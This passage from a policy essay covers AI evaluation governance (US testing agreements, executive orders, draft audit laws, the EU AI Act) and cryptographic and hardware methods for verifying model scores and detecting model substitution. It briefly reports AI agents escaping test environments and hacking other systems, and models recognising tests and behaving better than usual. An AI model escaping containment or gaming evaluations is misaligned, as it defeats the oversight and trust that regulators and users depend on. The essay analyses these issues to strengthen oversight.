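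A government also doesn't need to sell what it learns. If no hospital will pay to test a medical model, even though all of them could use the results, a health ministry could fund the test from taxes and give them to every clinic.

Officials also answer to voters, at least indirectly. Legislators can question the head of a public agency or cut its budget, and journalists can request its documents. The public has no comparable power over a nonprofit evaluator or a developer's own testing team.

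Voters can judge an agency only by what they can see, and a government can classify its results, which makes leaking them a crime and not just a breach of contract. Governments also buy AI for their own use and want their national companies to succeed, which gives them a stake in the results. A new minister can change what the testers look for. Public agencies have to compete for experts with some of the best-paying employers in the world. They also tend to work slowly, and a developer may replace the model they are testing within months.

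Hiring more experts would solve only part of the problem, because a government that took over the testing would still face open questions about how to do it well. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls effective assessment of AI an open technical and policy challenge, despite much research by universities, companies and governments.

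### American testing agreements

The US government tests models mainly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. On May 5, 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The agreements built on earlier partnerships, which CAISI renegotiated to reflect directives from the Secretary of Commerce.

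Developers may give CAISI versions of a model with safeguards reduced or removed. This matters because a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still be able to, and someone may later find a way around the refusal. Staff from across the government can help test the models, including in classified settings. A private evaluator without security clearance could not check a model's answers against classified information about weapons.

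By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It publishes some of its work, including a September 2025 comparison that rated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek behind American ones. The US government had a stake in that result, but DeepSeek's weights are public, so outsiders could repeat much of the work. They can't do the same for CAISI's results on unreleased American models.

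### The June order and its classified tests

President Trump's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), set up a separate process for models that are good at hacking. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified way of benchmarking hacking ability and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in intercepting communications, consults other officials and then decides whether a model crosses that threshold. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

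Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether a model still in development was covered, and could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The order expressly bars using these provisions to create a compulsory licence for new models. The government would therefore hold the test materials, records and verdicts, all potentially classified, but a developer could still refuse access to its models.

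The executive order counts the 30 days back from the date when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government would choose together to help protect critical infrastructure. The public might get the model some time after those partners. News reports, such as JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), often describe the 30 days as a period before public release instead.

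The order's history shows political pressure on public testing. An earlier outline asked for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), and officials dropped it after the industry complained of overregulation. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump cancelled a signing event planned for May 21 because he disliked the text and did not want to hinder America's lead over China. A shorter period may be a reasonable compromise, since each week of delay costs a developer sales. But the public cannot judge that without knowing which tests need more than 30 days.

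Thirty days is short for a thorough investigation. METR's assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic took about half a year of one person's work, so a government would need about six people for each model to do as much in 30 days. Hiring them could be difficult. Defense One reported that the US Tech Force, a programme the government launched in December 2025 to recruit technical staff, had brought in only ten people by late May. Not all of its recruits are AI testers, so this is only a rough sign of how slowly the government hires.

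### The framework that the White House kept private

On August 4, 2026, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia went to Washington to review a draft of the framework. Forlini reported that the White House had no plans to publish it and would share the details only with a select group of companies that might take part. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The White House's reason was unclear. It may have wanted to protect national security or to avoid comment from outside experts.

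A coalition of 28 organisations from across the political spectrum wrote to Trump on September 9 to ask for the framework's release (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026). The signatories include Americans for Prosperity, the Center for American Progress, Public Citizen and the R Street Institute. They accept that the government may need to withhold some parts for confidentiality or national security, but they want it to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

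The letter's most practical argument is that if only the largest companies know the rules, smaller developers and open-source projects are at a competitive disadvantage, and the large companies may shape the rules to suit themselves. A start-up whose model is good at finding software flaws, for example, would need to know how close the model is to the threshold, what access the government would want and how to dispute a decision. The letter's other main argument is that Congress needs to see the framework while it writes its own AI laws.

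The White House could meet most of this request without making its tests less secure. It could publish who decides, which kinds of ability count, how long a review takes and what happens after an unfavourable result. It would still have good reason to keep the hacking problems and any newly discovered software flaws secret, much as universities keep exam questions secret but publish the syllabus and marking rules.

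### An accord without definitions

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the term that Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

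| Layer | Who is responsible | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff who run the controls | Monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure it does not hack other systems |
| 2 | A separate internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems |
| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the other three and make sure that the company fixes problems |

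The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to a summary in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The board's power to make demands of companies will matter more than its size.

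Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out a gap in the third layer. The accord calls for independent assessments but does not define who is qualified to make them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could give a demanding auditor wide access, while another could hire the firm that designed its controls and ask it to check only a few of them, and both would have kept their promise. Customers could easily mistake the second audit's narrow findings for a general endorsement.

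Avani Desai discloses in the article that she runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance. Stricter rules about qualifications would probably bring such firms more business, but the criticism of the accord is still sound. The signatories could easily have addressed it by adopting either the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for independence, published 11 days earlier, or its more detailed standard, published nine months before that.

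### The case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue in *Taking Standards Seriously* that private bodies are better placed than governments to write such definitions. They favour voluntary standards that companies, engineers, academics and civil society groups agree on through open discussion, as they have for much of the internet. Such an AI standard might set out how to test a model's robustness, what developers should disclose about its training data and known limits, or how to report a flaw. It would be specific enough to check, unlike the many published lists of AI principles.

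Mueller and Yoo call their approach "second-best" because no real regulator can be expert, fast, cheap and answerable to the public all at once. Democratic procedures take time, and the best experts often have a stake in the industry. They therefore compare private standards with regulation as it works in practice, rather than with an ideal. In their view, private standards make better use of the knowledge of people close to the technology, adapt faster and spread more easily across borders. Several private standards can also compete, so companies can abandon a bad one, whereas a bad government specification binds everyone.

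They support this with examples from computing. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption system that would have let law enforcement read protected messages. Few people used it, and the government abandoned it within a few years, partly because the researcher Matt Blaze had published serious flaws in it. By contrast, Wi-Fi prevailed over Bluetooth for connecting devices to local networks because it was faster and had a longer range. Standards bodies can compete too. Tim Berners-Lee and other web pioneers left one they considered too slow and founded the World Wide Web Consortium.

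These examples only partly fit AI reliability. Wi-Fi users could see that it was faster, but the buyer of an AI model often can't tell whether it passed a strict test or a lenient one. Competition between tests could then favour the easiest to pass, as competition between credit rating agencies favoured the most generous. The Clipper Chip case also supports outside scrutiny as much as it supports private standards, because an outside researcher exposed the chip's flaws.

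Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that voluntary standards bind nobody and that companies can capture the bodies that write them, but they believe good institutional design and government support can keep these problems under control. They mainly compare private standards with traditional regulation, but the two can be combined. The EU, for example, relies on two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that support its AI Act. A private body could likewise decide how to measure a model's error rate, and a government could require every developer to publish the result.

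### Licensed auditors in the United States

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a draft law in Congress, would require large frontier developers to undergo audits by "independent verification organizations" licensed by CAISI. These developers are companies that have started training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. Each would have to hire a licensed auditor within a year of the law's passage and every six months after that.

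The auditors would have much stronger rights than METR had at Anthropic. Developers would have to give them unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and the auditors would describe any material limit on that access in their report. The lead auditor would sign a statement that the report omits nothing material and that the firm has no conflicts of interest. If the auditors decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, they would have seven days to tell the government.

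Under the draft, the developer would still choose the auditor, an arrangement that the proposed clearinghouse would replace. CAISI's director could order extra audits to reproduce earlier findings, like the repeated readings in Gujarat, but here the developer would have to obtain the extra audit itself. A lenient auditor would risk losing its licence if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards. But the draft would remove another reason to be strict by making licensed auditors immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except claims for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

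The public would see little of the auditors' work. Their reports would go to CAISI and would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets people request government records. CAISI would publish periodic, redacted summaries of the combined findings. If one of six large developers failed its audit, a hospital might learn that one company had failed but not which one. State attorneys general could ask for the full reports. Information that companies give CAISI could become public only with their consent.

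Developers themselves would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new frontier model, the results of their risk assessments. They could redact trade secrets, but would have to justify each redaction and keep the removed text for five years. A developer that knowingly misrepresented these risks could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day the violation continued.

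All of this applies only to catastrophic risks. The draft limits these to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and that involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes by an AI acting without human oversight, or a model escaping control. A chatbot giving thousands of patients slightly wrong drug doses would not qualify. The draft does direct CAISI to work with industry on reliability, and it authorises $100 million a year for the centre. That would pay for 100 tests at $1 million each if CAISI did nothing else, but the centre would also have to license auditors and study foreign competitors. It would close after three years unless Congress renewed it.

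On July 23, Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the draft, and Scott Franklin introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the bill draws on that draft. The bill would require independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

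### What the states require

American states have moved faster than Congress. New York and California have passed a series of laws on frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). California's law of September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Illinois has gone further by requiring independent audits from 2028.

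The Great American AI Act would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. OpenAI has proposed a federal law based on recent and pending state laws. Khan (2026) calls this approach "reverse federalism" in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. A single national rule would save developers from satisfying many different ones, but states could no longer try stricter rules of their own.

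The ban would still let states regulate what happens once a model is in use, which is when most questions about everyday reliability arise. For example, a state could require companies that sell medical chatbots to have them tested on drug doses and to publish the error rates. The federal draft's narrow idea of risk would not prevent this.

### The European Union

The European Commission already has much of the legal power that American officials lack. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots. It can demand documents from a provider, request access to the source code, and evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can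 fine a company for refusing access for an evaluation. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with $365 million for a full year of the American draft's daily penalties.

The Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk", to assess and reduce such risks. An accompanying code of practice gives outside evaluators a part in that work. The European Commission's AI Office is trying to settle the question that the American accord left open. In July it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. According to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on October 21, evaluators should know the subject, be able to test for systemic risks,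 and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

The scoring system is still a proposal, and the workshop's participants suggested changes to how it would measure financial and managerial independence. Scores can show degrees of dependence that a pass-or-fail test would hide, but only if the AI Office scores independence separately from expertise. With a single total, an expert team that earned most of its income from one developer might score the same as a less skilled team with no ties.

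The Commission has had these enforcement powers for only four months, so there is little evidence of how it will use them. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The companies could argue that these incidents are exempt, because the Act doesn't cover research and testing on models before they reach the market. The public may not learn much even from a successful investigation, because the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets.

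### Government AI institutes

Britain created the first government institute for testing advanced AI in November 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. It began without legal power to demand access to models, so it has relied on agreements with developers. The institute publishes research and gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart published reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

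In its 2024 account of how it evaluates models, the institute said it would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests, and would publish selected results without proprietary or security-related information. Confidentiality is a reasonable way to protect secret questions, but readers can't tell how many results the institute left out, just as they couldn't on Arena.

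An international network of such institutes began work in November 2024, with members from Europe, North America, Asia, Africa and Australia. In an early joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested ordinary aspects of the reliability of Meta's Llama 3.1, including its general knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether its answers stayed true to a given text. The institutes could easily discuss these tests in public because anyone can download Llama's weights and repeat them. Sharing results on closed models is harder because each institute has its own confidentiality agreements with developers.

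### Does the secret only move?

These arrangements differ more in what officials can see than in what the public can see.

| Arrangement | Can a developer refuse? | What officials can see | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | Yes | Unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards | Some reports, and the number of evaluations |
| Executive order of June 2 | Yes | Covered models and classified test results | The order, but not the framework as of September 9 |
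| Accord of September 29 | Yes | Nothing beyond what companies volunteer | The text of the accord |
| Great American AI Act draft | No, if it is large | Full audit reports | Developers' own reports and combined audit findings |
| EU AI Act | No | Documents, the model and its source code | Whatever the Commission can release without exposing trade secrets |

Governments that hold measurements of model reliability have so far mostly kept them secret, as companies did. This is still an improvement, because someone other than the developer can check the developer's claims. METR could correct Anthropic's August risk report only because Anthropic had shared the private version. A regulator with the right to see that version would not have needed Anthropic's goodwill. But citizens then have to trust the regulator, which may want to protect a national champion or avoid embarrassing a president who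 has praised the industry.

Governments also keep results secret because of what they have chosen to measure. Their tests concentrate on hacking, weapons and loss of control, where publishing details could help an attacker, rather than on everyday errors. The US government crash-tests new cars and publishes a star rating for each model. It could test AI products for everyday errors and publish ratings in the same way without revealing anything dangerous.

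If governments hold the measurements, public access to them therefore depends on a legal duty to publish. For everyday reliability, a law could require an agency to release its results unless it can show that releasing a particular result would be dangerous. For classified tests, it could require a public list of each model's name, the test date, the general subject, the reason for withholding the result and the date when that reason expires. CAISI could publish such a list of its 40 evaluations without revealing any test questions, although it might have to leave out the names of some models until they are released.

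## Can a measurement be checked without trusting whoever made it?

Readers of a published error rate normally have to trust the developer, evaluator or government agency that produced it. They don't have to trust it as much if they can repeat the test. When the model or the questions are secret, cryptography and secure hardware can provide evidence that the test was run as described.

### Repeating the test

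Suppose a developer reports that a model gets 95% of drug-dose questions right, and a hospital suspects that the true figure is 92%. The hospital can write new questions of the same kind and reject the developer's claim if the model does too badly for bad luck to be a likely explanation. The number of questions it needs is about

n = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁))²

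where p₀ is the claimed accuracy and p₁ the suspected one. The constant 1.645 keeps the chance of rejecting a true claim at 5%, and 0.842 gives the hospital an 80% chance of rejecting the claim if the accuracy is really 92%. With these figures n is (0.587 / 0.03)², or about 380. The hospital would reject the claim if the model scored below about 93.2%.

Detecting smaller differences takes far more questions, about 3,100 to tell 95% from 94%. The formula also treats the developer's 95% as exact. If the hospital had to measure two models itself, it would need a separate set of about 830 questions for each to detect a three-point difference.

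The hospital also has to test the model under the same conditions the developer used. It needs the exact version of the model, the wording of the prompts, the tools the model could use, the marking rule, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (2024) shows how much a missing detail can matter. Meta had reported a score of 29% for its Llama2-13B model on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, without publishing its prompts. The researchers got 7% when they asked for the answer directly and 43% when they asked the model to reason step by step. They used only about 15% of the questions, but chance can't explain gaps of that size.

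Published studies often leave out details needed to check their results. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) found that about 91% of the ChatGPT evaluations it examined supplied their prompts and 53% their code or data, but only about half supplied both. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed 89 researchers, and 82% stressed that a study should state the exact version of the model.

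Even with a complete description, no one can repeat a measurement once the provider withdraws the model. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the 15 models named in the study were no longer available when researchers tried to query them on August 17, 2026. Other models were never available to outsiders. According to *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), the developers of Llama could not run two competing models, so they had to copy the scores from those models' own technical reports.

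### Committing to a test in advance

If the questions are secret, outsiders can't repeat the test, but they can make sure that the keeper doesn't change it afterwards. The keeper uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. The procedure has four steps:

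1. The keeper puts the questions, reference answers and marking rules in a file, adds a long random number called a salt, and publishes the hash of the result.
2. An evaluator runs the test on the model.
3. When the test is no longer in use, the keeper publishes the file and the salt.
4. Anyone can compute the hash again and compare it with the published one.

Cryptographers call the published hash a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains that a commitment must be hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the file, and binding, meaning nobody can later pass off a different file as the original. The salt is necessary for hiding. Without it, someone could find out whether the answer to a question was A, B, C or D by hashing all four and seeing which one matched. Computing a salted hash takes negligible time; *ReplayAudit* (2026) measured 0.079 milliseconds for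 a short record.

If the hashes match, the questions are the ones the keeper fixed at the start. They may still be bad questions, and they may have leaked before or after the commitment. The match also doesn't show that the evaluator used these questions or reported the model's real answers. A dishonest keeper could commit to ten tests, run them all, and reveal only the one with the most convenient result. Readers could detect this from a public log of every commitment, which would show nine hashes the keeper never explained.

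A keeper who wants to go on using a test can hash each question separately and reveal only some of them, chosen at random by outsiders. If 42% of the questions had errors, as in FrontierMath, a sample of ten would contain at least one faulty question 99.6% of the time. The outsiders would still need an expert who could recognise the error.

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing questions on sensitive subjects, such as bioterrorism, with only the hashes of their answers. Anyone could then mark a model's answer by hashing it, without learning the right answer if the model was wrong. This requires answers with one exact form, since "5 mg" and "5 milligrams" have different hashes. The answers also have to be hard to guess, because protecting them with a secret salt would stop honest testers from computing the hash.

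### Secure hardware

Testing a closed model on secret questions normally means giving the developer the questions or giving the evaluator the weights. A trusted execution environment (TEE) lets both sides keep their secrets. It is an isolated part of a computer with encrypted memory that even the computer's owner should be unable to read. The chip contains a secret key, which it uses to sign an attestation, a statement of which software is running inside the TEE.

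Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to run evaluations in a TEE:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the questions and the testing software.
2. The TEE starts from a public software image and creates an encryption key. The developer and the auditor check its attestation.
3. The developer sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. Only the software inside the TEE can decrypt them.
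4. The software runs the test and releases one overall score, with an attestation that contains the hashes of the model and the test. Both go into a public log.
5. When the developer later offers the model to the public from a TEE, each reply comes with an attestation that links it to the audited model and its score.

The auditor can test the model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the questions. *TRUCE* (2024) adds a cryptographic commitment to the test questions. Experts inspect the questions beforehand, and the trusted execution environment (TEE) then checks that it has received the same ones.

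Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's secure servers, which had no graphics processors (GPUs), so they had to use a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight. It produced only 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, which is 2.2 times the $2.61 price on similar processors outside a TEE and about 48 times the $0.12 price on the GPU. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times for the GPU comparison, but that is the ratio between the ordinary processors and the GPU. At the prototype's speed and price, 380 answers of 500 tokens each would take about 29 hours and cost about $11, which is acceptable for a test run only once.

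Most of the overhead comes from the lack of a GPU. Newer GPUs have their own TEEs, and Cai, Shi and colleagues measured how much using one slows an Nvidia H100 in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). For a model with 8 billion parameters, throughput fell by 15% with a single request and by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. The largest models need many GPUs working together, and according to Schnabl and colleagues, the H100's secure mode did not support this.

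The developer and the auditor still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have broken TEEs before. Running the audit on several manufacturers' hardware would let readers choose which attestation to believe, but a single broken TEE could then leak the weights or the questions. Schnabl and colleagues would also let a developer audit a compressed model and deploy the full one, but a score for one can be a poor guide to the other. In their tests, the compressed model got 51.4% of a set of academic questions right and the full model got 58.9%, though part of that gap came from running the two with different context sizes.

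### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

A zero-knowledge proof lets people rely on mathematics instead of trusting a chip. It is a file that anyone can check to confirm that a statement is true, without seeing the secret data behind it. In an evaluation, the secret data is the model's weights, and the statement is that the weights with a certain hash produced certain answers to certain questions.

Checking such a proof takes much less work than running the model again. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work, can be checked without repeating it. Suppose someone claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. Repeating the multiplication in the usual way takes about 69 billion multiplications of individual numbers. A checker could instead draw a random list of 4,096 numbers, r, and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes about 50 million.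 If all the arithmetic is modulo a prime number near 2 billion, a wrong C has at most about a 1 in 2 billion chance of passing. Proof systems extend random checks like this to the whole model, and they use commitments so that the checker doesn't need to see the weights.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, gave the first complete demonstration for evaluations. A zkSNARK is a type of zero-knowledge proof that is short and requires no conversation between the two sides. In their system:

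1. The developer converts the model into a circuit, a long list of arithmetic relations, and publishes the hash of its weights and a key for checking proofs.
2. The developer runs the model on the test questions and stores the inputs and outputs.
3. Software produces a proof for each answer. This is the expensive step, and it can happen later.
4. The developer publishes all the proofs, or combines them into one that reveals only the score.
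5. A customer who doubts a later answer can ask for a proof of that answer too. The developer fails the challenge if it can't produce one with the same hash.

Their examples were small, such as image classifiers and a copy of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Proofs for larger models were slow or incomplete for some time. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) tested its method on separate components of DeepSeek-V3. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an older system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) needed 526 seconds on ordinary processors for GPT-2 Large with an input of just 16 tokens.

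Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents FlashProve, and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system from the company MoonMath.ai and compares it with FlashProve. The table uses Solberg's figures for both systems.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | Llama 4 Maverick, with 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B, with about 32 billion each |
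| Speed on one GPU | About 111 tokens a second, in batches of 24 | About 44 tokens a second (4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds) |
| Longest input reported | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | 106 to 477 MiB |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No, so it suits open models |
| What it checks | By default, one token per proof | The whole reply, including random choices between tokens |

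Proving an answer with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. Such overhead would be prohibitive for all of a popular chatbot's traffic, but an evaluation involves far fewer answers. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, so proving 380 answers of that length would cost about $24 and take one GPU about ten hours.

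Both systems, however, prove facts about a modified model. Ordinary AI software uses rounded decimal numbers, and its results can change slightly with the hardware and the number of requests handled at once. To get an exact statement to prove, FlashProve and Sable replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most probable token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The whole-number versions of two newer models came within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two benchmarks. A 1.7-point difference would be more than half of the three-point gap the hospital was trying to detect. A developer can avoid the problem by serving the whole-number version to customers.

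Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, takes a different approach, which despite the name is an independent researcher's project. The provider runs its normal software, commits to a record of the computation, and proves only a random sample of it to within rounding error. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong, k samples catch it with probability

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

Song uses 105 samples for each of three kinds of check, because a dishonest provider could secretly retry until the samples missed its cheating. With the default settings, a provider could still skip just under half of the work, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply. Lowering that limit to a tenth would make the proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation. Song argues that real cheating is cruder. For instance, a provider that sends a whole request to a cheaper model gets all of the work wrong. The prototype took 450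 seconds of GPU time on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which is far from commercial scale.

None of these proofs would reveal that a developer had trained the model on the questions before committing to its weights, or had tested 50 versions and published a proof only for the best. A proof of the score also has to cover how the answers were marked. This is simple for multiple-choice questions, but if a doctor marks them, readers have to trust the doctor.

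### Is it still the same model?

A correct score is of little use to customers who get a different model from the one tested. A provider can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model or by quantizing the advertised one (storing its weights with fewer bits). Many companies also sell access to models that others developed, so the company that answers a request may not be the one that published the score.

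Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where they get it. They found 17 such services in 187 research papers and tested 24 model endpoints from three of them. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, which compares a model's replies to special prompts with those of known models. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 83.8% right through the official API and about 37% through the shadow APIs. Twenty questions would almost always reveal a gap that large. Zhang and colleagues chose popular services, so the failure rate may not apply to others. They treat a fingerprint as supporting evidence, not proof, of which model replied.

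Subtler substitutions are much harder to detect from text alone. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the replies of quantized models from those of the originals, but the classifiers' accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. Asking a model what it is doesn't help, because few models can correctly state their own size and the provider can instruct them to give another name. Rerunning a benchmark takes too many questions. Quantizing Llama-3-70B lowered its accuracy on one test from 78.17% to 77.84%, and by the hospital's formula, detecting that drop would take about 97,000 questions. A loss that small may not matter to a customer, but the test covers only one kind of question. A dishonest provider could also recognise a well-known benchmark and use the real model only for that.

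Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, developed a better test for open models. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts to the provider and then uses a local copy of the advertised model to calculate how surprising each reply is:

z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

Here sₜ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the local copy gives to token t of the reply. Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance sₜ would have if the local copy picked the token. Replies from the advertised model should mostly have z near 0. A different model will sometimes choose words that the advertised one would rarely use, which raises z.

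Honest providers also use different temperatures and other settings, which shift the scores of all the replies together. The auditor therefore first finds the temperature at which the 200 scores average about zero, then counts the replies with z above 3. A count above a threshold of five to eight, depending on the model and the type of request, is evidence of substitution. The audit costs less than $0.16 in API fees and takes a few minutes of GPU time.

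The table shows how often 200 requests were enough to detect a provider that claimed to serve Qwen3.8-27B but answered some requests with another model. The replies were up to 400 tokens long.

| Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% of requests | 25% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
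| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The case in the last row is a serious blind spot, and doubling the number of requests didn't help. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of the 26 honest endpoints in the study, and far lower on most. At 6.9%, a customer who ran the audit monthly would have a 58% chance of wrongly suspecting an honest provider at least once a year. In most audits, the test also flagged a provider that openly added its own instructions to every request. Some heavily quantized models passed.

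In the same study, the test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) never detected substitution when it affected 10% of requests. Mei and colleagues had adapted the test and calibrated it to tolerate honest differences in settings, so its own developers might have got better results.

API-TAIL requires a model's weights, so an outsider can't use it on a closed model such as Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra. Customers of a reseller can compare its replies with those from the official API, as Zhang and colleagues did. But if the developer changes the model, customers can compare the new replies only with older ones, and unannounced changes have gone undetected for weeks. For closed models, stronger evidence would have to come from the developer, as attestations or proofs.

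The developer would have to prove only a random sample of its replies. If it used a substitute model for 10% of requests, a customer who demanded proofs for 29 randomly chosen replies would have a 95% chance of picking at least one from the substitute. At Sable's price for a 32-billion-parameter model, the proofs would cost less than $2. The developer would have to commit to the model beforehand and answer the requests before learning which replies it would have to prove.

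### Whether the test measured the right thing

If a developer had proved a FrontierMath score in early 2026, the proof could have been valid even though many of the benchmark's problems were flawed. Similarly, if a model recognises a test and behaves better than usual, secure hardware will accurately record the better behaviour.

A proof also can't establish a test's construct validity, which is whether it measures what it is meant to measure. The hospital could have proof that a model answered 95% of 380 drug-dose questions correctly and that the same model writes every reply its nurses receive. But if every test question gave the patient's weight and kidney function, and the nurses often leave these out, the model could make many more mistakes on the ward than on the test. A pharmacist who compared the test with a week of the nurses' questions would probably notice the difference, provided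 whoever holds the test let the pharmacist read it.

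## Do developers act on what outside evaluators find?

A pharmacist may discover that a chatbot gives wrong doses when nurses leave out a patient's weight, but only the developer can change the model. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on November 18, 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for evidence that developers make such changes. For most of the serious findings they examined, they found no public record of an adequate response.

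### What the study counted

Casper and colleagues started with 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, or about 2.5 each. The researchers then narrowed these down:

| Group | Number of findings | Share of the group above |
|---|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 | |
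| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 | 18.8% |
| Findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 | 84.8% |
| Findings without a specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response | 154 | 86.0% |

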